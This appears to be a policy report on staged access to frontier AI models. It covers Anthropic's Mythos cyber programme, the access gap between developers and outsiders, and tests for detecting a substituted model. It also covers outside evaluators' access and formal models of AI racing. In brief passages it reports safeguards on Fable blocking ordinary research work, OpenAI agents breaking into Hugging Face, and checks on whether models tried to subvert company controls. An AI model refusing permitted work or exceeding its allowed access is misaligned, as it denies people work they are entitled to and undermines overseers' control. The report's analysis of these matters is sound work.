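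Mosk gives the best independent evidence on the large companies. He compares the twelve launch partners and IBM with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to those firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them.

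Mosk also finds that the share of the admitted companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves without any reduction in attacks. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that disclosing more flaws would lead to more attacks. It also fits Mosk's suggestion that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found, which might have prevented later attacks.

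The study can't establish how long a window should be. Anthropic chose large American companies, which differ from Chinese ones in many ways, and the data run to October, long after Fable's release. Mosk therefore measures the effect of access to Mythos on these companies, not the effect of nine weeks of exclusive access. He also sees when companies issue fixes, but not when users install them.

### The critics' case

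In the models of Gans and of Landolt and colleagues, there is only one defender, who gets the AI early. In practice, most defenders had to wait. Chinese and Russian companies could not join at any point, nor could independent researchers who earn payments, called bug bounties, for valid reports of flaws in other companies' software. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* supports giving defenders early access, but warns that utilities, hospitals and government agencies may fall behind because they lack money and expertise.

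Anthropic replies that its partners' software is so widely used that fixing it protects billions of people who never touch the model. It also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits. Fixes to the partners' software help a hospital that runs Windows and installs updates promptly, but they don't protect software the hospital built itself, and they don't help while they wait to be installed. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry* makes a similar point about banks, which may need months to identify, approve, test and deploy a fix.

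The effect on independent researchers was mixed. Mosk estimates that after the launch, those who had worked only on the admitted companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They stayed in the market, and their move probably helped some excluded companies by bringing human experts to code that Mythos had not searched. But the researchers had no choice about losing their advantage on the software they knew best.

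People outside the first group may also get access during the window. City AM mentions reports that a group on a private Discord channel got into Mythos on launch day through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. If attackers also have the model, the window delays access only for people who respect the restriction.

Others have focused on the lack of patches. In May, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Lawfare asked whether vendors were patching, and saw good reasons to expect staggered access to have little impact.

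Anthropic answered in May that most of the flaws were still inside the 90-day period, that it was probably missing some patches, and that publishing details early would endanger users. The first point was reasonable at the time, but the 90 days have since passed. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. Some of the rest may be false alarms or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, but these are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

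Companies that fix their own code have done much better than volunteers who maintain open-source software. In the first three weeks of the code scanner Claude Security, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. This fits Gans's argument about incentives, since a company suffers when its own product fails and a volunteer mostly doesn't. But companies also have more staff, so we can't tell whether willingness or capacity explains the difference. Either way, funding maintainers might have helped open-source software more than a few extra weeks of exclusive access.

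Anthropic has also made its claims easier to check. It now publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later compare the hash with the full details to confirm that the finding hasn't changed, but not that the flaw was serious. When reviewers assessed 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical, they confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. Results also vary between projects. The security firm VulnCheck describes one set of findings that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

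A restricted release may also serve as publicity. Alex Stamos of the AI safety start-up Corridor called Anthropic's warnings a "marketing schtick", according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* argues that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic couldn't afford a general release, and that hinting at unproven powers was good for the company's valuation. Tests by the start-up Aisle add to the suspicion by raising doubts about the model's lead. All eight of the cheap open-weight models it tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

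But Aisle ran its models on the relevant code, which is much easier than searching a whole operating system for an unknown flaw. Government tests also found a real lead. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes working exploits, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Mythos Preview 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, the lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller, at 157 working exploits to 120. The charge about motives is harder to dismiss, because a restriction can protect the public and also advertise the product. Anthropic's large price cut in June fits the suggestion that cost played a part. But Mosk's results, which come from public records and not from Anthropic, show that the admitted companies disclosed many more flaws, so Glasswing had a security benefit even if it may also have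 been good publicity.

### What should end a stage?

A developer could open a model to the next group on a fixed date, after a particular test result, or when its safeguards are good enough.

A fixed date lets everyone plan and pushes defenders to act. Earlier research on disclosure, which Landolt and colleagues build on, found that software companies patch sooner when given a deadline of moderate length. Without a deadline, companies with early access have a reason to ask for more time if that access gives them an advantage over competitors. But a fixed date doesn't adjust to the amount of work. The chance that every flaw is repaired after 20 weeks is 89% with ten flaws and 31% with 100. Even with ten, there would be almost no chance of a complete repair in two weeks, the time OpenAI waited in November before selling models comparable to its restricted security model.

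A practical test would be whether the model still finds serious new flaws at a high rate in the most important programs. Once that rate has dropped, more time gives defenders less. A test could instead measure repairs directly, for instance by requiring patches for 90% of the serious flaws found. But on the November figures, that requirement would have kept Mythos-level models from the public indefinitely, and the slowest maintainers would have controlled everyone else's access. The test based on new flaws would also fit well with Kembery and Reed's proposal that developers publish in advance their criteria for extending access.

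Anthropic used the third approach for Fable 5, releasing it based on its safeguards rather than on how many flaws defenders had fixed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though these tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. If safeguards work that well in practice, a general release gives the public most of the model's benefits while attackers still can't use its hacking capabilities. Defenders who keep a less restricted model, as Glasswing partners did, then keep their head start. Defenders outside the project, however, must keep waiting for such access or apply through one of the vetting programmes.

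Safeguards can fail suddenly. A newly discovered jailbreak can end the first group's head start overnight, no matter how many repairs remain. A rival can also end it by releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards, or by publishing such a model's weights. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. So even a developer that relies on safeguards should try to speed up the repairs.

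In November 2026 Anthropic applied the same test again and decided to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general release only three weeks before the essay, so the standard is evidently higher for more capable models.

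Amodei gave no end date for this pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the six weeks in the headlines refer to a separate decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least that long. Internally, Anthropic is trialing a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Amodei has proposed a longer wait for the industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

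The pause on general release is some evidence that Anthropic takes its safeguard test seriously, since Amodei described the delays as costly. They may have cost less than he implied. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after his essay appeared, though the essay contained several announcements and one day's trading doesn't show which ones investors liked. A bigger weakness is that Amodei named no error rate or jailbreak result that would end the pause, so outsiders can't check whether the company lifts it too early or keeps it too long. One remedy would be to set a date as well as a test. On that date, the developer would either open the next stage or publish the test result that prevented it.

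## What do insiders have and know that outsiders do not?

A company that builds a product on a hosted model knows less than the model's developer, which knows how it trained the model, what it plans to release next and what it is holding back. Economists call this information asymmetry. The developer's staff also have a separate advantage because they work with better models. Even if the developer told the company everything about an unreleased model, the company would still have to work with the old one. Access to the new model without explanation would leave the company to learn by trial and error what the staff already knew.

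Insiders may be able to do more than outsiders with the same underlying model. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff often have "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can also let a model read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do any of these things on the company's servers.

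### Five sources of the access gap

Nardo's (2026) LessWrong post, *Model access for third-parties*, lists five causes of the access gap, starting with the one likely to be most severe. It focuses mainly on outside safety researchers and auditors, and sets aside rival developers and the general public. Most of the argument also applies to product builders, though not always as strongly.

The most severe cause of the gap between insiders and outsiders is that a developer may never release its best model, or may release it only to partners such as the military. On 1 July 2026, soon after Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to the US government's order, Nardo wrote that he expected governments to make releases harder. He put the chance that this would be the last generation of models anyone could buy at perhaps 10%. A commenter asked how companies could keep their revenue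 growing without releasing better models. Nardo replied that they could sell existing models to more customers, show new ones privately to investors or move into other businesses. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies (quoted in Willison, 2026). The evidence so far favours those who doubt that public releases will end, since OpenAI went on to sell GPT-6 Astra to the public. But Anthropic's November pause on general releases shows that a developer can hold back new models at least for a while.

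Delayed release is a milder version of the same problem. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that major models spend months inside the company before release, and that a company has less reason to sell a model that could speed up a competitor's research. Nardo thinks these delays did little harm while each model was only slightly better than the last. The delays may get longer as governments and safety checks slow releases, although the need for revenue gives companies a reason to release sooner.

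Nardo expected safeguards to matter much less, partly because outside safety researchers did not seem to be complaining about them. Several researchers then reported problems in the comments. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, even on Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy, said Fable fairly often blocked work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking things through. A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would damage METR's ability to measure how well AI can do AI research. But another researcher had used Fable for work on small language models, totaling about two million tokens (fragments of words), without trouble. These are anecdotes from the model's first weeks, and Anthropic has since relaxed its biology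 and cyber classifiers, but they undermine Nardo's argument, which relied on the absence of complaints.

Price and usage limits can also keep outsiders from using a model as heavily as the staff do. Nardo expects prices to rise but thinks safety organisations could still afford access if developers charged them no markup, because philanthropists may have billions of dollars to spend. A product builder has to recover the price from its customers, while a supplier that sells a competing product pays only what the computing costs.

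Finally, staff can adapt a model to their own work by training it further or building software around it. Google, for example, gave its engineers an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data, according to AI Frontiers. Nardo doubts that outsiders lose much from this, since a model tuned for a company's internal tasks should also be good at similar tasks elsewhere. One commenter objected that this holds for people who use a model to get work done but not for people who study it. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves under pressure need to fine-tune it and examine its internal workings. Builders fall between these two groups. OpenAI explains that performance depends partly on the "harness", the surrounding setup that governs how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Builders can write their own, but the developer's staff have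 had longer to learn what suits the model.

A job at the developer may not guarantee access either. The same commenter thought the leading company might restrict its best model to fewer and fewer of its own employees.

### What a delay could cost

Nardo measures the gap by "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up work. If $U(T)$ is the uplift from the best internal model at time $T$, and outsiders get models after a delay of $\delta$, then insiders have an advantage of

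$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}.$$

If uplift doubles every three months, a three-month delay always leaves outsiders working at half the insiders' speed. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the same delay leaves outsiders working at a smaller and smaller fraction of the insiders' speed. Nardo assumes that doublings get faster in this way, and takes figures for software research and development from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The percentages below are outsiders' uplift as a share of insiders'.

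| Date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Outsiders, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× (71%) | about 1.5× (54%) |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× (11%) | 3.3× (4%) |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× (5%) | 9× (0.5%) |

The first row is when AI automates coding in the model's forecast, and the last is when it reaches superintelligence. Nardo thinks public models will probably trail internal ones by three to six months, and that insiders' advantage could therefore grow from about twofold to sixtyfold. On that view, giving outside organisations equal access might be worth more than multiplying their staff by ten.

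All of these numbers are a model's forecasts, and Nardo put question marks beside the two outsider figures for June 2028. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software research. Suppose an auditor spends half of the working day on interviews and negotiations that AI can't speed up. With the February 2029 figures, the insiders' uplift of 84 on the other half would make the whole job 1.98 times as fast, and the outsiders' uplift of 9 would make it 1.8 times as fast. The insiders' ninefold advantage would shrink to about 10%. A software company does more of the work that the table describes, so builders may have more to lose from a delay than the auditors Nardo had in mind.

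### What inside information is worth

Insiders' other advantage is their knowledge. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier company is as useful as letting an outside safety researcher learn everything 2.5 months earlier than they otherwise would. Company employees whom Buck asked informally gave a similar median answer.

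Buck thinks the most valuable secrets concern safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and which problems they run into. Knowing early what models can do matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Competition has since shortened these periods. Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after its staff began using it, although the public waited another two months for Fable 5. Buck considers secret algorithms least important, because few of them have mattered for safety.

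The estimate is low partly because employees mostly learn the secrets of one company, and partly because they often fail to predict events. ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it. Buck also hears a lot from friends at the companies, so an outsider without such friends would be further behind.

A product builder would value different secrets. Details of character training would be of little use to most start-ups, but seven months' notice of GPT-4 could have saved one from building a feature that the new model made redundant. Buck's method might give a much larger number for builders.

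The 2.5-month estimate covers only information, so it doesn't contradict Nardo's table. If AI is improving fast enough, a short lead in time can go with a large lead in productivity, and Buck warns that two months would then also contain far more news. Buck expects competition to shrink the insiders' lead in the near term. But if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that it gets well ahead of its rivals, it will face less pressure to release anything, and its lead in both models and knowledge could grow.

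### Which model is answering?

Outsiders also struggle to tell how large the gap is. A developer pays for a named model and gets back text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalizes the problem. Given a prompt $x$, the advertised model produces an answer $y$ with probability $P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)$, and the system the provider actually runs produces it with probability $P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)$. The developer wants to know whether the two distributions match but sees only answers from the second. A useful test must rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a dishonest one, and still work when the provider tries to evade it.

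A provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response would reveal this. Honest providers' answers also vary, because providers choose different randomness settings and add their own hidden instructions. The paper's test works because such settings make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model writes particular answers that look odd under any setting. The researchers tried the test on nearly 144,000 responses from real services. Competing tests that had to allow for the same honest settings could not detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

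A tester needs a copy of the advertised model to judge how surprising an answer is for that model. The experiment used Qwen and Gemma models, which anyone can download, but customers have no copy of Claude or GPT. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) states that many auditing techniques assume privileged access, and that checks based only on a model's answers are often easy to defeat.

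None of this is evidence that frontier developers secretly swap models, but suspicion alone can deter people from using a model. One commenter on Nardo's post stopped using Fable for some research because they feared it was silently giving worse help. Even a perfect test could confirm that customers got the model they paid for, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had a stronger one in reserve.

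Developers could reassure customers in several ways, but most of them reveal sensitive information. A notice whenever a safeguard intervenes, which Anthropic now provides, tells honest users what happened but also helps attackers work out what triggers it. Keeping an old version available unchanged lets outsiders repeat their tests and reveals almost nothing, though it uses computing capacity. Developers could also show log-probabilities, which record how likely each word was according to the model. These allow much more precise checks, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that people can use them to work out a model's size and architecture. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could in principle show that a particular model produced an answer without exposing its weights, but it is still too inefficient for computations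 of this size. To find out about a model that customers can't use, someone has to inspect the company or compel it to report.

### What companies must report about internal models

Kwon and Casper studied the main American and European rules as of January 2026 and found that models used only inside a company could escape much of their oversight. It is often unclear whether the rules apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, but neither defines "extensively", a word that helps determine when their duties begin. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and nobody has tested where that exemption ends. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could not be enforced against a system that never left the company.

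The rules also suit products with distinct versions better than internal systems, which staff can continuously retrain and connect to other systems. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer must reassess a risky model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. The Code requires a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market, but for a purely internal model, the main document is a general safety framework.

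Regulators also can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Customers, journalists and researchers notice what a released model does, but they can't observe an internal one. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these leave out the underlying test data and aren't independently checked. They are also confidential, so a builder can't read them to learn what its supplier is holding back.

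### What evaluators get to see

Some outside evaluators do get inside access. *Expanding External Access* separates evaluators' access into what they can do with a model, what information they receive and how much time they have. It defines three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Work with the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, including versions without refusal training; read its raw reasoning | Outlines of training topics and internal test results; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
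| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it; see log-probabilities | Test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change its internal states | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the paper interprets AL1 as the minimum. The Code does list 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

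Outsiders' access improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so at least one outsider could see what they had not released. In June, METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Nardo adds that evaluators who are allowed to study an unreleased model generally can't use it to speed up their own research.

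In October, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish.

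The four assessors that OpenAI announced in November have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its work includes testing whether models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

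Critics pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

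The criticism about staff contacts is serious, because an assessor that talks only to approved employees may never hear about the problem it should investigate. But the programme will go beyond earlier practice by letting Goodfire, another of the four, analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training. In January, *Expanding External Access* reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

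Product builders mostly benefit from this work without learning much from it. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computer systems the agent was using. Finding such flaws protects companies that rely on the product, even if they never hear the details. Public reports can also give builders an independent view of a model's abilities and risks, but evaluators have to keep most of what they see confidential. METR (2026) sorts non-public information into six levels of confidentiality and applies them even to facts about its access and its relationships with developers.

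Builders also need to know things that evaluators don't investigate, such as when a model's successor will go on sale, what it will cost and whether the supplier plans to launch a competing product. Evaluators' job is to find out whether a model is dangerous. METR's team at Anthropic also can't see customer data, so it would struggle to check what the company does with the data that builders send it.

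## Would giving rival developers access slow the race or speed it up?

A developer can't see which models its rivals are holding back, so it has to guess whether it is ahead or behind. If it could use its rivals' best internal models, it would know, and might slow down as a result. But those models would also help it build its own next model faster.

Access could slow the race by removing the fear that a rival has a hidden lead. It could also make a lead less valuable, because rivals would soon be able to use whatever the leader built. But it would help lagging developers catch up, which would leave the leader less time for safety work. It would also give more developers the models that are best at speeding up AI research. Just seeing a rival's model can show a developer which lines of research work and help it persuade investors to fund them.

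The calming effects of access matter only if developers would slow down once they felt able to, and some of their leaders say they would. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such remarks are easy to make, but they suggest that part of the hurry comes from what each company expects the others to do.

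### The fear of a hidden lead

In an online debate about whether AI companies should make their models harder to steal, one participant argued that better security might make the race worse, because a country that can't steal its rival's best model can't check how good it is. Suppose two developers are equally capable, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each invests more to guard against it. Each then responds to the other's extra investment with more of its own, even though neither wanted to escalate. If they could check each other's models, they could both stop escalating.

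In this example, access gives the developer less reason to hurry because the two developers are level. If the 30% is a good estimate, in three cases out of ten access would confirm that the rival is ahead, and the developer would have more reason to hurry than before.

The same participant compared access to knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has, which can keep both sides from building more out of caution. A critic saw three differences:

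- Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any warheads, but access to its model gives you the model's abilities.
- Warheads do little to help a country build more warheads, but AI can automate much of the research that produces better AI.
- The comparison assumes that each side's guess about the other is right on average. The critic thought AI companies underestimate how close their rivals are to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, the truth would alarm them.

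The reply accepted that AI's ability to speed up AI research was an important argument against spreading models, but gave less weight to the other two points. Computing power may matter more than the model, in which case a country with a copy but few chips would gain little. And companies that underestimate each other now might overestimate each other later, much as the world underreacted to COVID and then overreacted. The critic added that a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more. AI has no obvious point at which more stops helping, so two developers who learn they are level may still both want to pull ahead.

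The critic also described a scenario in which a leader, X, has an AI agent that can automate 90% of AI research. With X's computing power, the agent needs about four months to train a much better successor, which needs another four to train a superintelligence. The rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take it 20 months. But neither side knows these numbers. If Y has a copy of the agent, X thinks Y might finish in as little as 5 months, so X won't risk slowing down. Without a copy, Y would need at least another 12 months to build an equivalent agent. X could then count on 17 months, spend more than half of its computing power on safety, and use the time to negotiate. These totals include only one of Y's two steps, and adding the other would raise both totals but leave the 12-month difference.

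In this scenario Y has the weights and can run the agent as much as its computers allow. With hosted access, X could let Y send enough requests to judge the agent's ability but too few to run a research programme on it. X would keep most of its 12-month lead, and Y would know how far behind it was. Participants in the debate recognised that Y, like ordinary customers, can't easily confirm that X is serving its best model. Hosted access would also have less of a calming effect, because X's lead would still be worth having.

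Y might also react badly to learning how far ahead X is. But if rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, alarming news can't make them try much harder. The main danger would then come from giving them enough use of the model to speed up their work. The effect also depends on who receives access, which could make the race safer if a reckless developer gives it to a careful one, and more dangerous if the roles are reversed.

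### Sharing every internal model

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would require a developer that starts using a model internally to also serve it to researchers at rival developers, with access going far beyond a few test requests. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research, which now gives a developer an advantage in every field at once.

Suppose Google DeepMind has the better model for science and Anthropic has the better model for coding. Anthropic could use its coding model to build a science model that beats DeepMind's. But if DeepMind could use the same coding model, Anthropic would lose that advantage. DeepMind might build the better science model, because it could combine Anthropic's coding model with its own scientific data, which Anthropic couldn't use. Each developer would prefer to let someone else pay for the coding model and to spend its own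 money on things its rivals couldn't use. If they all reasoned this way, coding models would improve more slowly without any rule requiring it.

This argument holds only if revenue from customers wouldn't cover the cost of developing the model. In an invented example, a better coding model costs $10 billion to develop, gives its maker a research advantage worth $8 billion and brings in $6 billion from customers. A developer that can keep the model to itself gains $4 billion. One that must share it loses the research advantage and would lose $4 billion overall, so it doesn't build the model. If customers would pay $12 billion, the developer builds it either way. The proposal's author admits that coding models earn a lot of money and that sharing would remove only one of the reasons to build them. Rivals would presumably also pay for access, which would make the model more profitable.

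The author lists other problems that the rule would have to solve. A developer could give rivals a weakened version or charge them so much that they could hardly use the model. Someone would have to decide which companies count as rivals. A price cap would only partly help, since a developer short of computing capacity could still offer the model at a low price but in tiny amounts. The developer's own staff would also keep the advantage of the software they had built around the model.

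Admittedly, the rule would probably speed up AI progress in the short run, which is its most serious drawback. Developers that had fallen behind would return to the race, and it is harder for many companies to agree on a slowdown than for a few. Free-riding would slow progress only later, once developers had changed their investment plans. If the most dangerous period is only a year or two away, the rule could speed up progress before then and slow it too late to help.

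A rule that covered only American companies would also reduce the United States' lead over China, whose developers could keep automating their research. The author thinks China might join, because such a rule helps those who are behind. The author also thinks compliance would be fairly easy to check, because each side would only have to confirm that it was getting the models the other used. That seems optimistic, because it is hard to discover a model that a company doesn't admit to having.

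Whatever its effect on speed, sharing would make it harder for any single developer to keep the most powerful model to itself, and it would let rivals' safety teams test models that only their makers now see. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were using an internal research model. But developers have strong reasons not to share voluntarily, as Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access in 2025 suggests.

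### What rivals learn about each other

People debating hidden leads assume that information calms rivals, but formal models show that it can also make them race harder. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each loser, where $e$, called enmity, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. When $\mu$ is large, capability matters more to winning than cutting safety does.

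The paper compares three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
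| Two teams, $e=0.5$, $\mu=0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are safest because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. Real developers know roughly what they have, so access is more like a move from the middle column, where capabilities are private, to the last one, where they are public. This move makes disaster more likely in the first race but less likely in the third, where losing hurts less and skill matters less. A weak team cuts corners when capabilities are private because it assumes it is behind, while two teams cut corners when capabilities are public if they discover they are close.

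In this model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_1-k_2)\right)},$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if $m$ is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. In the paper's main example, with $e=0.9$ and $\mu=1.44$, public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. If a small lead barely changes who wins, close rivals have little reason to cut corners, and those who find that they are far apart compete less.

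Whether AI is a decisive race therefore matters more than whether rivals are well informed. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Nardo's table assumes, a lead of a few months could soon become overwhelming, and showing two rivals that they are close would be dangerous. If competitors can usually catch up, as they have for most of the past few years, the same information would do more good than harm.

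Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Good information might have prevented this buildup. But the Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 prompted the United States to revive its own delayed satellite project, and it launched a satellite four months later.

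These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it. The missile case also shows that learning a rival is weaker than feared doesn't always make a country stop building. After the United States discovered that it was ahead, it kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### What a lead is worth

The models so far treat access as information only, but access also makes rivals more capable. Armstrong and colleagues' model can show what this does, although they don't use it that way. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is

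$$s=\frac{d}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $d$ is its lead over the second team. A team with a large lead can afford to be careful, and so can one that wouldn't mind losing much. Access reduces the lead, because it helps the second team. It can also reduce $e$, because losing hurts less if the winner will let you use what it built. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity.

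Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.8 and $e$, which measures how bad it is to lose, is 1. The chance of disaster is then 20%. If access cuts the lead to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 70%. If access also cuts $e$ to 0.3, the chance falls to zero, and if it cuts $e$ to 0.375, the chance stays at 20%. In this model, access makes a race safer only if it reduces $e$ by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

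One reason to treat access now and access later differently is that letting a rival use today's model mostly narrows the leader's lead, whereas a believable promise of access to the winner's future models mostly makes losing less bad. The promise is probably safer, but it is much harder to make believable, since the winner would have little reason to keep it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an extreme form of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes what it learns about building more capable AI. Nobody can then get ahead by hurrying, so developers slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative example, three competing developers that don't share in this way get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months. A common limit on the share of their resources they put into research would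 extend this to 69 months. Gan also finds that safety audits alone, such as those in the White House's September 2026 agreement with AI companies, don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

Gan's result supports the logic of internal model transparency, but that proposal falls well short of Gan's ideal. Developers would share finished models but keep their data, computing power and knowledge of how they trained the models to themselves. They could still get ahead, so they would still have a reason to race, and their rivals would be closer behind. Partial sharing could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness. Sharing that stops suddenly could be too. If the leader cuts off a rival that has already used one powerful model to speed up its research, the leader has to race to stay ahead.

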